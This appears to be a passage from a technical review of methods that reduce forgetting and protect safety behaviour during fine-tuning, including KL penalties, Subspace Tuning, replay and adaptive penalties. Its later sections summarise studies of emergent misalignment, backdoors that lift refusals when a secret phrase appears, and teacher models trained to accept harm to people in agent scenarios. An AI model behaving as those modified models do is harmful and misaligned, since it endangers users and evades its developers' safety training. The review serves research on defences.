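In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) studied a case where retention is harder. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on other models' reasoning about science, finance, pathology and medicine. Fine-tuning caused large losses on older benchmarks, and the model's code often no longer compiled. SDFT also caused heavy forgetting, although it trains on the student's own answers. In a separate test on science with models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered scores on older abilities by 30 to 40 points.

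The same study also tested a reverse-KL penalty toward the original model during supervised fine-tuning. Weak penalties didn't prevent forgetting, and strong ones suppressed learning without preserving the old abilities. Using KL to repair the model after fine-tuning, for a purpose similar to that of the Thinking Machines Lab repair, recovered only some of the lost abilities and reduced the model's gains on the new task.

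Their own method, Subspace Tuning (SST), has no penalty. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple parts. Each part responds to one input direction and produces one output direction, with a number that gives its strength. SST protects the strongest parts by removing their directions from every update:

$$\Pi(\Delta W)=(I-U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-V_kV_k^\top)$$

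Here $\Delta W$ is the update the optimiser proposes, and the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the output and input directions of the $k$ strongest parts. By default, SST protects 99% of them.

With SST, models with eight billion or more parameters stayed within about a point of their original scores in the science test and learned more than with ordinary fine-tuning. Chavan and colleagues also measured forward KL from the original model on WikiText-2, a collection of general text that contains none of the new tasks. SST reduced this KL by a factor of two to four, so closeness and retention again went together, this time with KL measured on unrelated text. However, SST achieved both through a limit on the weights. A direct penalty on the outputs produced neither a good trade-off nor reliable retention.

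The researchers' explanation is that the strongest directions hold the old abilities, but one of their experiments complicates this. They trained a small Qwen model on eight examples with each version of the method until it fitted them almost perfectly, then measured how much its loss on ordinary sentences had risen.

| | Rise in loss | Share of weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
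| No restriction | 13.0 | 98% |
| Restrict the gradient before the optimiser uses it | 0.72 | 69% |
| Restrict both the gradient and the update | 3.28 | 0% |
| Restrict the update only (SST) | 0.13 | 0% |

The version with 69% of its change in protected directions did less damage than one with none there. Avoiding those directions can't be the whole explanation, although SST, which avoids them, did best. The number of free directions may matter as well. For a square matrix of width 4,096, protecting 99% of the parts leaves 41 input and 41 output directions. An update then has 1,681 independent components instead of 16.8 million. (Matrices that aren't square keep more, and SST can also recompute the protected directions during training, which improves learning but weakens retention a little.)

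### Replaying old behaviour

Replay mixes examples of old behaviour into the new training data. In the mixture model, fine-tuning then preserves exactly the share of old behaviour that the data contain. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that this requires old examples in the data. If a developer instead trains a blend in which the original model writes a fixed 20% of the answers, and the data contain only new behaviour, the original model keeps its 20% but the trainable part still learns to drop the old behaviour completely.

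Replay has a different use in on-policy training, where a small batch may contain no example of the old behaviour even if the target includes it. If the model shows the old behaviour 1% of the time, 53% of batches of 64 samples will miss it, and each of those updates is computed from the new behaviour alone. Drawing 10% of the samples from the old behaviour reduces the chance of a miss to 0.06%. Reweighting the samples can then keep the average gradient the same, with no weight above 1.11.

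Developers often lack the original data, so they may use the model to generate a substitute. How much the model then forgets depends on when the data is generated. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, up to 34.6 points in the table above. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models were about as accurate as with ordinary fine-tuning, or more accurate, with little or no forgetting. Generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step, as GRPO does. Fine-tuning on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked, with slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

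What the model writes about matters too. Padmanabhan and colleagues had each original model rephrase the news articles and then trained it on its own versions. This preserved older skills no better than training on the original articles. The average loss across the four models was 14.5 points, compared with 12.1 for the original articles, and Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell from 85 to 50. The rephrased texts were still news articles and contained no examples of the model following a user's instructions. Thinking Machines Lab's replay data were also the model's own writing, but they were answers to chat prompts, and mixing them in preserved most of its instruction following.

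## Evidence on safety-trained behaviour

Late in their training, chat models learn to refuse harmful requests and give safe advice. This behaviour may be fragile, since fine-tuning on documents damaged mostly the skills models gained in chat training. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour, and can also make a model misbehave in ways that its training data never showed.

### Emergent misalignment

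In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it by fine-tuning models on risky financial advice, and even on examples that only expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences.

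One explanation is forgetting, in which the new training overwrites the safety training and behaviour from pretraining returns. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned models with the pretrained model from before chat training. On 1,414 everyday questions, the misaligned models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the pretrained model's. The pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation between questions, so the misaligned models hadn't simply gone back to their pretrained behaviour.

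Another explanation is that general misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs a smaller weight change to become generally misaligned than to misbehave in a single domain, and that the general solution is more stable, as reported in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules for training on risky financial advice, and none gave clearly better general behaviour at the same or lower training loss.

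In most of the runs, the model's general behaviour got worse as it fitted the harmful data better. A defence that only slows learning will therefore look effective, so a fair test must measure both how much the model learned and how badly it behaves elsewhere.

### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security. The datasets pair innocent questions with bad answers. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 general questions, to measure broad misalignment, and to 30 unseen questions from the training domain, to measure narrow misalignment. When the researchers trained on good answers instead, broad misalignment stayed at 1.3% or below.

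The study compared five defences. The KL penalty and LDIFS (the feature penalty from the image experiments) both compare the student with the original model on the fine-tuning examples themselves. LDIFS compares the hidden states at every fifth layer.

Two other defences push the model toward bad behaviour during training, so that its weights don't have to change to produce it. One adds a persona vector, a direction associated with malicious answers, to the model's activations. The other, inoculation prompting, uses a system prompt that describes the model as an evil assistant. The developer removes the vector or the prompt after training. Inoculation prompting is roughly the opposite of context distillation, because the prompt produces the bad behaviour during training and the weights learn less of it.

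The fifth defence mixes in ordinary conversations, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues chose these either at random or by a score. If $\ell_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on an answer, and $\ell_R$ is the original model's loss on it, the score is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{mis}}-\ell_R}{\ell_R+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ stops very small values of $\ell_R$ from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. The researchers drop refusals from the selection because they made the trained model less coherent.

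The table gives the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, first for general questions and then for the training domain.

| Broad / narrow | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 1.9 |
| No defence | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
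| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
| Random conversations | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| Selected conversations | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Each score comes from a single run. For the KL penalty on legal data, the paper gives 2.2% in one table and 3.0% in another for the same setting, so differences between defences of less than a percentage point mean little.

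The KL penalty removed about 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset. It also removed 31% to 62% of the narrow misalignment, so part of its effect comes from the model learning less. But a weaker penalty on the medical data halved broad misalignment, to 10.3%, and left narrow misalignment at 52.5%. The penalty must therefore do more than slow learning, at least on that dataset.

Selected conversations reduced broad misalignment about as much as the KL penalty did, or more, and left narrow misalignment unchanged. Kaczér and colleagues count the unchanged narrow misalignment as an advantage, because a company that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' training to take effect. A company that doesn't want customers to train a model to give harmful advice might prefer the KL penalty. The KL penalty also produced fewer incoherent answers to general questions, between 0.5% and 2.3%, compared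 with 11% to 15% for selected conversations.

In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, broad misalignment was 0% to 5.8% with the KL penalty and 0.3% to 7.9% with selected conversations. The KL penalty did better on three of the four datasets, so which defence works better depends on the model.

### Where the KL penalty blocks learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the defences interfere with harmless training. One test changes the meanings of arithmetic operators. If "+" and "×" are swapped, for example, 4 + 2 is 8. Another test uses questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and each answer is a phrase from an accompanying text. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

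| | Ordinary operators | + and × swapped | − and ÷ swapped too | All four rotated | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the new meanings but did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning in Faroese. One likely reason for the difference is the original model's confidence in its wrong answers. It assigns nearly all the probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, and the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to that answer even when the task requires a different one. This resembles base-nine arithmetic, where a frozen teacher limited what the student could learn. In the Faroese task, the model can copy the answer from the text, so the original model may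 already give the right words a reasonable probability. It may have scored zero mostly because of the required answer format.

The optimum formulas don't predict such a complete failure. With forward KL, the penalty weight of 0.1 leaves the best student very close to the training data. With reverse KL, even a correct token with a reference probability of 0.001 would reach a probability of about 97%. The penalty was probably stronger than its nominal weight, which would happen if the program summed it over tokens but averaged the task loss. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the same nominal weight, and it protected general skills only unreliably, so developers can't assume that a weight from one study will work in another program.

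In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty lowers accuracy less when it is weak. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on school mathematics, which raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, accuracy was 88%, 78% and 61%. Persona vectors did much worse, with accuracies of 66% and 38% at the two strengths tested. Mixing in batches of ordinary conversations didn't reduce accuracy.

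### Whether the feature penalty was strong enough

LDIFS had almost no effect on misalignment or on anything else. The model learned the harmful advice, the new operators and the Faroese answers about as well as it did without a penalty. The result therefore doesn't rule out feature matching as a way to protect safety behaviour.

Kaczér and colleagues tried five weights for both penalties. These are the results on the legal data:

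| Weight | KL penalty, broad / narrow | LDIFS, broad / narrow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 / 22.7 | 25.3 / 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 26.8 / 21.5 |
| 0.03 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 26.0 / 21.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 26.9 / 20.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 25.3 / 22.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 26.8 / 22.0 |

In the KL column, the penalty goes from having almost no effect to preventing almost all learning. The LDIFS column stays flat over a hundredfold range of weights, and the other three datasets show the same pattern. A strong enough feature penalty must eventually stop the model from learning, because a model whose hidden states can't change can hardly change its answers. None of the tested weights was close to strong enough to do this. The researchers chose a weight of 1 because it was the largest they had tried, so the useful range may lie above it.

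The scale of the loss could explain this. In the image experiments, the program scaled each layer's features to length 1 before comparing them. The language-model formula has no such scaling, and a plain sum of squared differences over thousands of numbers would normally be large. Since the penalty had so little effect, the code may average over these numbers, making each one's contribution tiny. Measuring how far the hidden states moved with and without LDIFS would settle the question.

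Even a well-tuned feature penalty might do worse than a KL penalty. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers. A change in so few directions may add little to a squared distance that weights all directions equally but still have a large effect on the answers.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, designed a feature penalty with this in mind. They worked with guard models, which screen the requests sent to other AI systems. From 80 harmful and harmless prompts, their program finds 32 directions at each chosen layer that capture how the hidden states of such prompts vary, with extra emphasis on the difference between the two groups. With these directions as the columns of $U_\ell$ and a weight for each in $f_\ell$, the penalty is

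$$\sum_{\ell}\big\|f_\ell\odot U_\ell^\top\big(h_S^\ell(x)-h_R^\ell(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The comparison inputs $x$ are the safety prompts, whereas LDIFS compares the models on the fine-tuning data. The program also raises the penalty when its gradient conflicts with the task's gradient.

IBM's guard model Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful test prompts before fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless instructions and none afterwards. When it was fine-tuned with the penalty, it refused 15. This is encouraging, but the model trained without the penalty didn't comply with the harmful prompts either. All of its outputs were ambiguous, and its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts had become identical. It looks more like the model had stopped working than lost only its safety training, and the penalty may have prevented that general breakdown.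 The researchers describe the weights $f_\ell$ as Fisher information, but they are average squared activations, so they measure how large activations are along a direction, not how much that direction affects the output.

### After the penalty ends

A KL penalty can restrict misbehaviour to the training domain, but the restriction may not last. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that a small amount of further training without the penalty made the misalignment general again. This fits their explanation that general misalignment is the easier solution, which the model avoided only because of the penalty. A company that uses a KL penalty in its own fine-tuning therefore can't rely on that protection if someone else trains the model further.

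Differences in response length can distort estimates of how long misalignment lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misaligned and then trained them on good answers. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers matched the lengths and kept the meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Length could also contribute to the benefit of mixing in ordinary conversations, and a test with length-matched conversations would show how much.

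### Raising the penalty on risky examples

A fixed KL penalty holds back harmless and harmful training alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, make it depend on the risk of each batch. A critic gives the batch a risk $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R),\qquad \beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

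Suppose $\beta$ can range from 0.1 to 0.9. At a risk of 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.18 and the penalty has about a fifth of the task's weight. At a risk of 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.82 and the penalty has 4.6 times the task's weight.

The critic can be a judge model that reads the outputs, or a simple classifier that reads the hidden states for a prompt before the model has written anything. On average, this classifier ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 90% of the time.

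Goel and colleagues tested five models with three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they trained the models only on harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, they trained the models to regard themselves as completely obedient. The third test used a backdoor, which makes a model refuse harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. The table shows the average percentage of harmful test requests that succeeded, calculated from their results. In the backdoor test, these requests contained the phrase.

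| | Before | Fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 3.9 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Obedient identity | 2.0 | 17.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Backdoor | – | 76.0 | 32.6 | 9.9 |

These tests can't establish Goel and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is an artefact of fixed penalties. When every request is harmful, the critic's risk estimate should stay high throughout, so the adaptive penalty becomes a strong fixed one. A better test would use mostly harmless data, tune a fixed penalty to protect safety as well as the adaptive one does, and compare how much the model learns under each.

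The defences also depend on what the critic recognises as risky. Examples can teach obedience without containing harmful requests, which may be why both defences removed less than 60% of the damage in that test. Emergent misalignment would be even harder to detect for the classifier that reads only prompts, because the questions in that training data are harmless. A judge that reads answers is more likely to detect it, though those datasets were filtered to remove obviously bad answers.

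### Mixing in safety data

Mixing safe examples into the fine-tuning data doesn't require a reference model during training, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the protection from these examples weakens as training continues. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data. Before fine-tuning, it was 1.5%.

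| | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Harmful data with safety examples | 25.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Database code | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Database code with safety examples | 20.0 | 28.0 | 38.5 |

With harmful data, the harmful and safety examples give opposite answers to similar requests. The student that fits them best mixes both behaviours, and longer training brings the model closer to that mixture. Database code doesn't contradict a refusal, so the damage from training on it must come through shared weights. The safety examples helped even less with database code, removing only a quarter to a third of the added risk after five passes and about 15% after 20.

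Kaczér and colleagues got better results with selected conversations, but they tested an easier case. Their conversations cover different questions from the harmful legal or medical advice, so a model can fit both, and they trained for only one pass. Their experiments don't show whether a 5% share of selected conversations would still work after 20 passes.

On explicitly harmful data, the adaptive penalty seems to work better than safety data. In Goel and colleagues' test with 20 passes, harmful requests to the same Llama model succeeded 3.7% of the time with the adaptive penalty and 69% with Lisa, a method that alternates between the user's data and safety data. However, in that test the penalty mainly has to prevent learning, while safety data have to compete with what the model is learning.

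Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a third approach that, like Subspace Tuning, restricts the updates. They remove the components of each task update that conflict with a few safety directions, which they can estimate from a single safe example. They report that this preserves nearly all the original safety behaviour, even in long training runs.

### What a flawed teacher passes on

A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. In the backdoor experiment, half of the training data showed refusals, which should make a model safer on requests without the secret phrase. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 17.0% of these requests. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 3.3%, but fine-tuning with the adaptive penalty reduced it only to 12.3%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate fell from 18.9% to 2.7% without the penalty and to 12.7% with it. In both models, the penalty blocked most of the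 backdoor but also much of the safety improvement.

A teacher can also pass on its faults to a different model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two variants of Qwen3-32B, one to accept harm to people when avoiding it would interfere with its task, and the other to avoid such harm. Both variants and the unmodified model then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three teachers could answer correctly, and trained students from other model families on the correct answers.

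The students were tested in scenarios where an AI agent can reach its goal only by risking harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm. The students in the last two rows generated their own answers and were trained with reverse KL toward the teacher.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
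| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's answers | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's answers | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own answers | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, own answers | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

The students also became better at the science questions, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would think the training had succeeded. The shift was specific to decisions of this kind. On two tests of compliance with harmful requests, the students of different teachers did not rank in a consistent order. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, based on a Mistral model, and one student showed hardly any. Tang and Yen gave their teachers these tendencies deliberately, so ordinary teachers may differ less.

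Unlike most subliminal learning, this transfer didn't require a shared base model. Part of it came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two modified teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap.

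These results suggest that a developer should examine the behaviour of a teacher or reference model well beyond the fine-tuning task. The unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided harm in only half of the scenarios, and a penalty for diverging from it would tend to keep a fine-tuned copy near that level.

Later safety training with direct preference optimization only partly repaired the harm-accepting teacher's students, raising their harm avoidance from 31% to 39% for Qwen and from 28% to 66% for Granite. The unmodified teacher's students reached 52% and 73% with the same training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students and made them comply with far more harmful requests.
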